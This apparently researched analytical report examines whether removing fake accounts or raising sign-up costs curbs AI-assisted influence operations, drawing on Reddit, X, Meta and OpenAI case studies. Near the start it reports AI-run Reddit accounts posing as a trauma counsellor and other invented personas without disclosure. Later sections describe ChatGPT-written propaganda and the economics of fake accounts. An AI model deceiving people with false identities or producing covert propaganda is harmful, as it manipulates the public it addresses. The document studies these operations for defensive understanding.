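The University of Zurich's experiment came much closer to a real operation. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They didn't tell the forum's users or moderators. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and sometimes claimed invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers read each comment before it was posted and reported that no user had suggested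 that AI was writing them.

Reddit's systems caught 21 of the 34 accounts, or 62%, over those months. Reddit banned the other 13 only after the moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025. The platform removed most of a set of persuasive, well-written AI accounts without being told to look for them, but the remaining 13 were enough to keep the experiment going to the end. With only 34 accounts, the percentage is at best a rough guide.

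AI may have had nothing to do with the bans. New accounts that comment heavily in one forum look suspicious even when people write the comments. Each account was also arguing with strangers about a different subject and had no reason to support the others, so Reddit would have had fewer signs of coordination than in a propaganda campaign.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of AI, because neither included a comparison group of accounts run by people. A proper test could, for example, open 200 accounts with the same kinds of phone number, device and internet address, give half to people and half to AI agents with the same instructions, and compare how many of each survived for three months. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Platforms' takedown reports don't allow the comparison either, since Meta's August report includes no networks that operated without AI.

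Meta argues that its defences still work against AI-enabled operations because it found these networks through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which AI can't easily hide. But a network that hid these signs successfully would not be in Meta's report. Meta also says it has not yet seen attackers use autonomous agents extensively at scale, so its record so far is mostly about people using AI as a tool.

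### Accounts that outsiders found

Another way to test a platform is to find a propaganda network, publish or report its accounts, and see whether the platform removes them. Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that fakes reports from real news organisations and sends them to journalists and fact-checkers, apparently to waste their time. In a June 2025 report, the Finnish research company CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech tracked the campaign's spread to new platforms. Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts. X had taken minimal action despite many reports.

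This is almost the opposite of StratCom's result, in which X removed 82% of fake accounts and Bluesky 55%. Bluesky's rates in the two studies are fairly close, but X's depend heavily on the type of account. The bots StratCom hired sell likes to anyone, mostly for cryptocurrency scams and other commercial promotion. An account that serves hundreds of unrelated customers has an unusual pattern of activity, which X may find easier to detect. X may also give spam higher priority than propaganda, or disagree with the researchers about which accounts broke its rules. The removal rates don't show which of these explanations is right.

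Other networks have stayed active after being exposed. Beyond the Vote, summarising evidence to British MPs, reports that more than 800 accounts from a network of 1,100 Russian bots were still active after the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had identified them. Together they were posting 11.1 million times a year, or about 38 times a day each.

Fake accounts may also be active for a long time before they are exposed. Many of the accounts described in DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) had been active since 2022, far longer than the 20-day average implied by StratCom's test.

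Audits of this kind tend to understate the share of fake accounts that platforms remove, because researchers can find only accounts that are still live when they search and miss those already deleted. StratCom's method has less of this problem because its researchers record each account as it delivers an order, though sellers presumably fill orders with whichever accounts have survived. Neither method can measure the share of all propaganda accounts that a platform removes.

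### How quickly sellers restock

The best measurement of recovery after a mass removal is more than ten years old. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months for about $5,000. They used the accounts to learn the merchants' habits, such as how they generated names and the order in which their software filled in the sign-up form. With Twitter's help, they searched past registrations for the same patterns and found several million accounts. Twitter disabled 95% of them, including accounts the merchants had not yet sold.

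The removal almost shut the market at first. The researchers placed new orders immediately afterward, and 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received no longer worked. One large merchant announced that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and only 54% did not work on delivery.

The accounts had cost about 4 cents each. If nine in ten don't work and the seller gives no refund, each working account costs 40 cents. If 54% don't work, it costs about 9 cents. So the most thorough removal on record raised the set-up cost roughly tenfold, but most of that increase disappeared within two weeks.

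The merchants recovered even though Twitter had targeted the suppliers as well as the accounts in use. An ordinary takedown leaves the suppliers alone. Detection was also a one-off, based on old patterns that the merchants could change. A platform that kept buying accounts and retraining its detector every week might keep prices high for longer, but the study didn't test that.

### Three China-linked networks

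In August 2019, Twitter announced that it had removed 936 accounts tied to a state-backed Chinese operation against the Hong Kong protests, along with a spam network of about 200,000 more (Newcomb, 2019, *China, Which Bans Twitter and Facebook, Is Running a Covert, Anti-Hong Kong*). Twitter said that the operators had created many of the 200,000 after its first suspensions, and that it had stopped these accounts before they became very active. In 2020, it disclosed another network that spread narratives favourable to the Chinese Communist Party. X, formerly Twitter, announced a third on 27 August 2026.

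| Announced | Accounts that carried the message | Wider network | What the company said about the wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 936 | About 200,000 | Suspended before it was substantially active |
| 2020 | 23,750 | About 150,000 | Amplified the core accounts |
| 2026 | About 200 | About 200,000 | Nothing about its purpose |

In 2026, X described a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 (0.1%) were posting about American AI and energy policy, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* and Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, both point out that X did not explain what the other 199,800 were for. They could have been amplifiers, ordinary spam accounts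 for hire, or accounts held for later use. Headlines about 200,000 bots attacking data centres therefore exaggerated the known campaign about a thousandfold.

X was also more cautious about who was responsible. In 2019 Twitter said it had "reliable evidence" that the Chinese state was behind the operation, whereas X referred to "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". Nothing public shows that the same people ran all three networks. At most, the similar totals suggest that somebody could still assemble a network as large as the one in 2019 after two very large removals and seven years of detection work. That isn't surprising, since StratCom found X accounts priced at 1.3 euro cents each, and 200,000 at that price would cost about €2,600.

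Outsiders would need to know when the operators of the 2026 network opened each of its 200,000 accounts, and what each had posted, to tell whether it was a rebuilt version of an older network. It could just as well be a small part of a larger group of accounts, most of which X never removed. Zhang quotes X's then head of product, who said in January that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million older accounts. If the network came from that pool, X removed 2–4% of it.

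In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes the takedown X announced in August as its first public one in years. X may have removed many other networks in the meantime, but without disclosures nobody outside the company can count how often they came back.

AI played some part in the 2026 campaign. TechSpot (2026) noticed that at least two of the images X published as examples had already appeared in OpenAI's June report on Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write posts about data centres. OpenAI published that report on 1 June, 12 weeks before X's announcement, though X may have suspended some of the accounts earlier. The overlap shows that AI made some of the posts, but it does not show whether software or people ran the accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher checked the bots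 X had blamed and found that most had no engagement at all.

### Networks that keep returning

Spamouflage is a Chinese propaganda network that mixes political posts with spam. It has survived repeated removals since 2019, when Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, named it. Graphika found it active again in early 2020. In August 2023, Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages belonging to the network, which had used click farms in Vietnam and Brazil. By then Meta had traced it to more than 50 platforms and forums, and said it had shifted towards smaller ones as the large platforms kept removing it.

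Google's figures also show the network persisting. Its Threat Analysis Group, which calls the network Dragonbridge, disrupted more than 50,000 instances of its activity in 2022, mostly YouTube channels, more than 65,000 in 2023, and another 10,000 in the first quarter of 2024. In 2023 that was more than a thousand a week, and the operators were replacing them at roughly the same rate. But 58% of the YouTube channels that Google disabled in 2022 had no subscribers.

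Some of the operators also changed their approach. In September 2024, Graphika described 15 Spamouflage accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as American voters and news outlets. One of the TikTok videos got about 1.5 million views, far more than posts from the mass-produced accounts usually got.

In 2022, Meta first reported Doppelganger, a Russian campaign best known for imitating the websites of real newspapers. By late 2024, the campaign was running huge numbers of crude ads on Meta's platforms, each with a line of text over an image and no link. Meta says its systems blocked most of them before anyone saw them.

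Meta says the advertisements stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month. They came back in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May the campaign resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel. Meta doesn't attribute the pause to its own defences, and because the tactics didn't change, it looks more like a change of plan or budget than a defeat.

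Meanwhile the organisations behind Doppelganger, the Social Design Agency and the state-linked ANO Dialog, started several smaller campaigns:

- The Social Design Agency ran 14 accounts and 7 Pages that posed as local news outlets for readers in the EU and Ukraine. About 1,300 accounts followed the Pages.
- ANO Dialog ran the network of 38 accounts that supported a pro-Russian party in Armenia's elections and had about 20,000 follows across Facebook and Instagram.
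- It also worked with a Russian PR firm on 83 accounts and 58 Pages that published slanted opinion polls in Moldova, the United States and elsewhere. These had about 8,900 follows.

Meta attributes this to steady pressure, which it says lowers the campaigns' quality and reach. Its own figures only partly support that claim. The blocked advertisements reached hardly anyone and the original operation built no audience, but the smaller campaigns did attract a modest number of followers. Removal seems to have pushed the operators away from volume and towards personas and local brands. That shift weakens firehosing, but language models are good at running accounts of this kind.

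The people behind a network can also return after its accounts are removed. Meta removed a Russian network of 16 accounts and 24 Pages aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, Libya, the Central African Republic and other countries. Some of the people behind it had previously been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll factory, which closed in 2023. About 64,600 accounts followed the network's Pages, and its operators had spent $27,600 on advertisements. To hide their location, they registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where their personas claimed to live.

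Operators now plan for removal. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept reserve accounts so that its brands could survive enforcement. It also used separate devices and staff for each brand, which makes it harder for a platform that finds one brand to trace the others. Russian operators targeting Hungary opened Pages months ahead, posted ordinary news on them, and renamed them all at once just before the campaign began. Such precautions lengthen the average life of an account, but they take money and time, and the simultaneous renaming is itself a sign of coordination.

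Meta concludes that disruption "rarely eliminates" threats and mostly displaces them, while raising operating costs. That fits the 2013 study, where the cost rose steeply and then fell back. A takedown's effect therefore depends on how soon the next one follows. Google's weekly removals probably kept Spamouflage's channels too young to gain subscribers, whereas a single large removal gives the operator time to replace the accounts.

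### When the accounts belong to real people

One mass removal had lasting effects, but few of its targets were fake. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts, mainly for promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues followed more than 500,000 American users before and after the suspensions (*Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, *Nature*, 2024). Less misinformation circulated afterwards, both overall and among people who had followed the suspended accounts. Many other users who had regularly shared misinformation left Twitter voluntarily.

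The study can't completely separate the effect of the suspensions from the effects of other events that week, including Donald Trump's ban and the end of the dispute over the election result. The result is also an imperfect guide to fake account removals. Some of the suspended users ran several accounts, but most were real people who had spent years gathering followers and friends on Twitter. Buying new accounts at 4 cents each wouldn't have restored those connections, and some of the people these users might have rejoined had already left.

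## Does removing fake accounts reduce influence, or only volume?

Twitter's suspensions after the attack on the Capitol changed what people saw because the suspended users had spent years gathering followers. Most fake accounts have almost no audience, so a platform can delete thousands of them with little effect on what people read. Sceptics conclude that takedowns reduce the volume of propaganda but barely change its influence. Their opponents reply that AI makes each account more persuasive, and that fake accounts can also do harm by appearing to be a large group of real people.

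### Most of the posts go unnoticed

In October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks of fake accounts that had targeted the US midterm elections. Its staff had linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran, and had removed the accounts. DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, helped analyse the data. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. The most successful tweet got 31,303 engagements.

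If Twitter had deleted only the networks' tweets without likes, the networks' output would have fallen by 84%, but they would have kept every like they had received. Whatever influence they had probably came from a small part of the other 113,531 tweets. DiResta says that real Americans overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the networks were trying to enter.

Likes can understate attention because most readers never click the button, and overstate it because a network can like its own posts. Still, a campaign that was reaching large numbers of people would be unlikely to get no likes on five out of six tweets.

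The best evidence on whether posts from fake accounts change minds comes from the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis et al., 2023) combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans with data on which tweets from the St Petersburg troll factory they could have seen. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and it fell mostly on people who identified strongly as Republicans. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

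This is good evidence against a broad shift in opinion, but weaker evidence about the few people who were heavily exposed. One per cent of 1,500 people is 15, too few to show whether heavy exposure changed their opinions. Strong Republicans also had little room to move further towards Donald Trump. *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023) cites Twitter's estimate that only 9% of the troll factory's tweets were about the election.

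The troll factory also reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, with a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak, according to figures cited in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Nobody has linked that Facebook exposure to survey answers in the same way.

Christopher Bail and colleagues had earlier reached a similar null result from a survey of 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) then studied a much broader population over a longer period and found significant differences in people's behavior before and after contact with the Russian accounts. The two findings are compatible, since people can post more without changing their opinions. A before-and-after difference is also weak evidence that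 contact changed people's behavior, because those who start talking with partisan accounts during an election campaign may already be growing more active.

If exposure is this uneven, which accounts a platform removes matters much more than how many. A takedown that deletes 99% of a network but misses the account with most of the audience has mainly removed accounts that few people saw.

### The distribution bottleneck

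In 2023, while many people were predicting a flood of AI-written falsehoods, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that the fears were overblown. They took on three predictions:

- **AI will increase the quantity of misinformation.** There is already far more than anyone reads. Demand limits consumption, and the people who want misinformation have no trouble finding it.
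- **AI will improve its quality.** Producers could already make convincing material and mostly don't bother, because their audience doesn't require it.
- **AI will personalise it.** A tailored message still has to reach its target, and the evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive was thin.

The same year, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* that false content was already cheap to make, and that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is reaching people who will believe it.

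Neither group changed its position in later work. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 deepfakes from the 2024 elections and found that half had no deceptive purpose and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence on elections again in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and still thought the alarm was excessive.

The bottleneck argument supports some takedowns. If text is abundant and audiences are scarce, an account with an audience is the operator's most valuable asset, and losing it sets the operation back. The argument counts only against removing accounts that nobody follows, which are easy to replace.

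The argument treats AI only as a tool for production, a weakness that was harder to see in 2023. AI can also help with distribution, as the automated comments in the Israeli "Mother-Child" network were meant to do. If such comments work reliably, even accounts with no followers can help build an audience, and removing them does some good.

### What AI adds to a single post

A fake account's influence depends on how many people see its posts and how much each post sways them. The sceptics' evidence is about how many people see the posts. Experiments suggest that AI is good at swaying people, though most of these experiments tested people who were already paying attention.

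*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) tested how Americans responded to real propaganda articles and to articles that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written on the same themes. Among people who read no article, 24% agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original articles and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. An old model therefore came close to matching professional propagandists, without the cost of paying writers.

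Conversation seems to persuade people more than articles do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Talking to a model shifted people's views 41–52% more than reading a fixed message. Packing the conversation with factual claims was the most effective tactic, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Similarly, Paul and Matthews said that in firehosing, the number of arguments can matter more than their truth.

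Hausen Lin and colleagues had voters talk with AI models before real elections (*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points.

All these participants had agreed to take part and stayed until the end. People on social media scroll past posts and often ignore strangers who start arguing about politics. The experiments therefore show how a fake account could affect someone who engages with it, but they don't measure how many people would engage.

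DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian influence operation, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Much of its content consisted of other outlets' articles, which the operators later used AI to rewrite. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, readers rated the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

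So AI raised the quantity of articles and roughly maintained their quality. But the damage came from over a dozen carefully made-up stories that the site spread alongside the rewritten news. Most were about corruption in Ukraine, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands repeated. The rewritten news made these stories look more respectable. Unread articles can therefore still help an operator by camouflaging false stories, and counting each article's readers would miss this.

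### Replies and apparent agreement

A post from an account with no followers reaches few people, but a reply notifies the person it answers, so an account with no audience can still reach somebody. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit used replies. In a draft of their results, the researchers said that their AI accounts earned a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed mind, three to six times as often as human commenters did. They dropped plans to publish after an outcry, and the figure is a poor guide to other settings because people on that forum had asked others to change their minds.

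Removing fake accounts can reduce influence when the accounts work by replying to people. Suppose each of the 8,333 accounts in the unsupervised network from the earlier cost example sends two replies a day, 1 reply in 100 starts a real conversation, and 1 conversation in 25 changes somebody's mind. The last two rates are guesses. The network would then change about seven minds a day, or about 2,400 a year. If the platform removed accounts twice as fast, 4,545 accounts would remain, and they would change about 1,300 minds a year.

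Removing fake accounts does little to reduce the influence of a campaign based on posts unless it removes the few accounts that produce most of that influence. In a campaign based on replies, every account contributes about equally, so influence falls in proportion to the number of accounts removed. The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from campaigns based on posts. However, operators who have tried mass commenting have achieved little so far.

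Fake accounts might also have an effect without persuading anyone. People often go along with what they think is the majority view, or keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. In a 2017 paper, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck compared surveys of Americans from before and after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought that others had become more supportive, but their own attitudes had not changed. If fake accounts shift perceptions in the same way, an attitude survey like the one about the 2016 election could miss the effect.

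In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2025), Tianqi Song and colleagues had participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. People who faced several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position, even though they knew they were talking to machines. Fake accounts that pass as people might exert more pressure, because people have more reason to care what their neighbours think than what a program outputs.

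An older experiment suggests that such pressure may have a threshold. In a 2018 study by Damon Centola and colleagues, groups of 20 to 30 people earned money by agreeing on a name for a stranger in a photo. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' accomplices began pushing another. When accomplices made up about a quarter of the group, the whole group switched. Smaller minorities usually failed.

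If something similar held online, an operator would need one fake account for every three real people in a discussion, or 5 accounts in a thread with 15 real users and about 333 in one with 1,000. A few accounts could capture a small forum, as Marat Burkhard's teams of three may have found in Astrakhan, so removing two or three could matter a great deal there. In a national argument with millions of participants, neither the accounts nor their removal would make much difference. But the one-quarter threshold comes from a game that paid people to match one another, and voters aren't paid to agree, so the real threshold might be much higher or not exist.

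### OpenAI's impact scale

AI companies that catch influence operations usually grade them on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Nimmo is now OpenAI's principal investigator for such cases.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond its starting community | Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" posts |
| Two | Several platforms without spreading beyond them, or several communities on one platform | Chinese "Data Center Bandwagon" posts |
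| Three | Several platforms, with signs that real audiences have picked it up | Russia's "International Burke Institute" |
| Four | Beyond social media and into the news media | Iranian articles under false bylines |
| Five | Prominent people, such as politicians, amplify it | Russia's "Dark Clark" |
| Six | It provokes a policy response, violence or other concrete action | None |

Campaigns that depend on fake accounts tend to score near the bottom of the scale. None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Two years later, OpenAI found that most "Tech and Tariffs" posts drew little or no engagement. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks score above 1 or 2.

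The Burke Institute did slightly better because it had an audience on Telegram. Its social media posts got few views, and its Facebook and Instagram accounts had almost no followers. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also describes a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Most of the operation's apparent audience was therefore on a service where Meta can't remove accounts. The institute also sought credibility by copying other people's work, which made up 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked on its website. Some of the copies named the wrong author.

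The scale records where a message travelled but not how many people saw or believed it, so a story in one tiny newspaper can outrank a video with a million views on a single platform. Ratings can also rest on apparent engagement. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because the network's websites had "information partners" who seemed to engage with it. By August 2025, OpenAI found that the operation's main X account had 172 followers and had never got more than four retweets. The most popular of its videos with an AI newsreader had 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anybody had reshared the videos.

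### A research centre with real researchers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes "Dark Clark", the first campaign the company has placed in Category Five. The campaign was run from Russia and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It also meddled in domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

The operators controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Under the name of its invented leader, Mia Clark, they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre. Much of the work was original research by these employees, who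 apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI concluded that the operators were in charge from their use of ChatGPT to draft reports about pay scales and whom to hire and fire.

Their boldest hoax required only an email address. By their own account, they posed as Lima's education authority in May 2026 and told schools there to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose followers killed tens of thousands of Poles during the Second World War. Some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about Ukraine spreading extremism then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026) traces one of them to the periodical *Myśl Polska*, where on 2 July Mateusz Piskorski described an event at a named school in Lima and accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting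 a nationalist version of history. A Polish member of the European Parliament also reacted to the story, which fits the scale's definition of Category Five.

The operators also made fake audio clips and fake leaked documents, and used ChatGPT to write some of the scripts. In Ecuador, one clip had the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. A TikTok video there falsely claimed that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed state water company employee warned in a fake recording that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

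OpenAI knows much of this from unreliable reports that the operators had ChatGPT write for their superiors. The operators took credit for things they hadn't done. For instance, they claimed credit for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, which investigators had already linked to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence network. The operators may have belonged to Politology, or they may only have been boasting. The press stories, fact-checks and official denials exist independently of the reports, so the Category Five rating doesn't depend on the operators' word alone. But the rating doesn't show that Latin Americans think worse of Ukraine.

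### False bylines and ignored comments

The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" allows a rare comparison of two methods because the same people tried both. They invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors abroad, using ChatGPT to polish the English and draft the pitches. Between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

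The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed, the company also sees that campaigns that get into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

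The scale partly creates that pattern, since it gives a campaign a four for appearing in the news media. Independent evidence on the Iranian articles is more mixed. CyberScoop notes that they often failed to attract comments or reactions, and not all of an outlet's 2 million followers read them. NPR also found that one persona had posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before they appear. Still, an article in an established publication benefits from its readers' trust, which a comment from an unknown account lacks.

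### What a takedown could have stopped

Removing every fake social media account in the Iranian operation would have deleted comments that hardly anyone read. The articles would have stayed online, because the fake journalists had dealt with editors by email. In the Russian case, a takedown could have limited the spread of the TikTok video and perhaps the audio clips, if it came before real people began to share them, but it could not have affected the letter to the schools or the newspaper stories.

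Timing also matters with sites like DC Weekly, because fake accounts are most useful to an operator at the start, when a false story needs somebody to notice it. Once politicians and ordinary users repeat the story, deleting the fake accounts removes a record of what they posted more than it reduces the story's influence. Removals are therefore most likely to reduce influence when they happen early, before a platform has gathered much evidence of coordination.

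Takedowns could even push operators towards more effective methods, as Meta's pressure on Doppelganger may have done. But the newer methods are slow and need people. The Iranian operators placed fewer than seven articles a month, a tiny output compared with the troll factory's. The Russian operators had to manage staff and a payroll, and OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Operators who switch give up the volume and repetition that define firehosing, so takedowns could succeed against firehosing without reducing these operators' influence.

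## Would it work better to make accounts harder to open?

A platform can also act before a fake account posts anything, by making accounts harder or more expensive to open. In the earlier cost formula, takedowns shorten the survival time T, while a barrier at sign-up raises the set-up cost S. The platform can raise S without working out who is fake, which helps now that AI-written posts are hard to recognise. But the barrier also affects every honest newcomer, and it does nothing about accounts that already exist.

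The estimates below assume a budget of $1,000 a day and that each account survives 20 days, roughly what StratCom's test implied for X. As before, running an account costs 2 cents a day with an unsupervised model and $1 a day with human writers.

| What the operator needs for each account | Set-up cost | Accounts run by AI | Accounts run by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the account is already in stock | $0 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
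| Phone verification for X, average price | $0.10 | 40,000 | 995 |
| Phone verification with an American number | $0.26 | 30,300 | 987 |
| Average phone verification and a $1 fee | $1.10 | 13,300 | 948 |
| Phone verification with a Japanese number | $4.93 | 3,750 | 802 |
| Proof, rented from a real person, that the account holder is human | $10 (a guess) | 1,920 | 667 |

A fee of $1 an account would cut the AI network by two thirds and the human one by 5%, but even at $10 the AI network would be almost three times the size of the human one.

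### Phone numbers

Many vendors of phone verifications use SIM boxes, devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards. A group of SIM boxes is called a SIM farm. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that associates of the farms travel to countries where they can buy cards in bulk with little or no registration, then carry them to the farm. Police can intercept the cards because they are physical objects.

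A single platform has little power over this market. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge price study, told the University of Cambridge that one SIM card can open accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card by selling accounts on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from accounts on other platforms. If one platform learns to reject a vendor's numbers, the vendor loses that income but can still sell accounts on the others.

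Governments can do more because they can make SIM cards harder to get. Photo ID rules help explain why verifications cost so much in Japan and Australia. Russia recently banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications on Russian numbers, though vendors based in Russia still sell other countries' numbers. In April 2025, Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms.

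Police have also gone after the sellers. In October 2025, Austrian, Estonian and Latvian authorities arrested seven people accused of running a SIM farm and renting out its numbers. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) lists 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers among the seizures. The service offered numbers registered to people in more than 80 countries, according to The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025). Europol attributes the 49 million fake accounts mentioned earlier to this network.

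That is about as many fake accounts as Facebook alone was acting against every four days at the end of 2025. The police also seem to have seized only the farm's latest stock of cards. If a card can open one account on each of 500 platforms, 49 million accounts would take at least 98,000 cards, more than twice as many as the police found. The crimes that the agencies list are mostly fraud, along with extortion, migrant smuggling and the distribution of child abuse images. They don't mention propaganda, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how many of the accounts, if any, belonged to influence operations.

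Nobody seems to have published a comparison of prices before and after the raid, though the Cambridge index could supply the data for one. One large seller, SMS-Activate, closed that winter. It was among the four vendors behind the Cambridge figures, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Davis dates the closure to 29 December in *SMS Activate Alternatives*, and Doğan dates it to 22 December in *I Tested 8 SMS Verification Services After SMS-Activate Shut Down*. No evidence links the closure to the raid, and customers had many alternatives. Davis recommends ten, and Doğan spent $50 at each of eight. However, Doğan's comparison first appeared on the website of a verification service, which has an interest in the results.

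Phone checks burden people who have no phone or don't want to give a company their number. Some rent numbers for privacy, from the same kind of service that scammers use. In a Privacy Guides forum thread, *Europol dismantles SIM box operation renting numbers for cybercrime*, one user describes switching to an authenticator app and then losing access to a rented number. The user says the account was locked within 48 hours anyway.

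### Fees and waiting periods

In October 2023, X tested a fee it called "Not A Bot". New users in New Zealand and the Philippines had to verify a phone number and pay $1 a year before they could post, reply or repost (MacRumors, 2023). People who didn't pay could still read, watch videos and follow accounts. X said that subscriptions had proved to be "the main solution that works at scale", but it also earns money from them.

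A fee of a dollar a year per account would barely affect the Iranian operators who ran 35 accounts aimed at Americans. The AI network of 40,000 accounts in the table has to replace 2,000 a day, so it would pay $2,000 a day in fees, twice the operator's whole budget. A fee therefore works against volume, which firehosing relies on, but hardly at all against a few carefully made personas. It also shuts out people who can't pay online and anyone who worries that a payment record will connect their name to their posts.

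A voluntary fee for a verification badge is a weaker barrier, because an operator can open accounts without paying it. If the platform also ranks paying users' posts higher, an operator can buy badges for a few accounts to get extra reach.

Another option is to limit what accounts can do in their first weeks, such as how often they can post, but some operators already wait before using new accounts. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found that the Chinese-language spambots active on X in May 2024 had all been created in April. DFRLab thought the operators were probably letting the accounts age so that X's new anti-spam measures would be less likely to catch them.

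A 30-day limit would force the operator of 40,000 accounts to keep another 60,000 in reserve. At 10 cents each, the reserve would cost $6,000 once. After that, the limit would cost the operator almost nothing unless the platform found the accounts during the wait. It would mainly hurt people who join because something is happening, such as a witness to a protest who opens an account to post a video.

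### Labels that show where an account is based

In November 2025, X began showing on each profile where the owner opened the account and where it is currently based, which X works out from internet addresses. The label doesn't stop anybody from opening an account, but it can make a fake persona hard to believe, such as a retired miner from Ohio whose profile places him in China.

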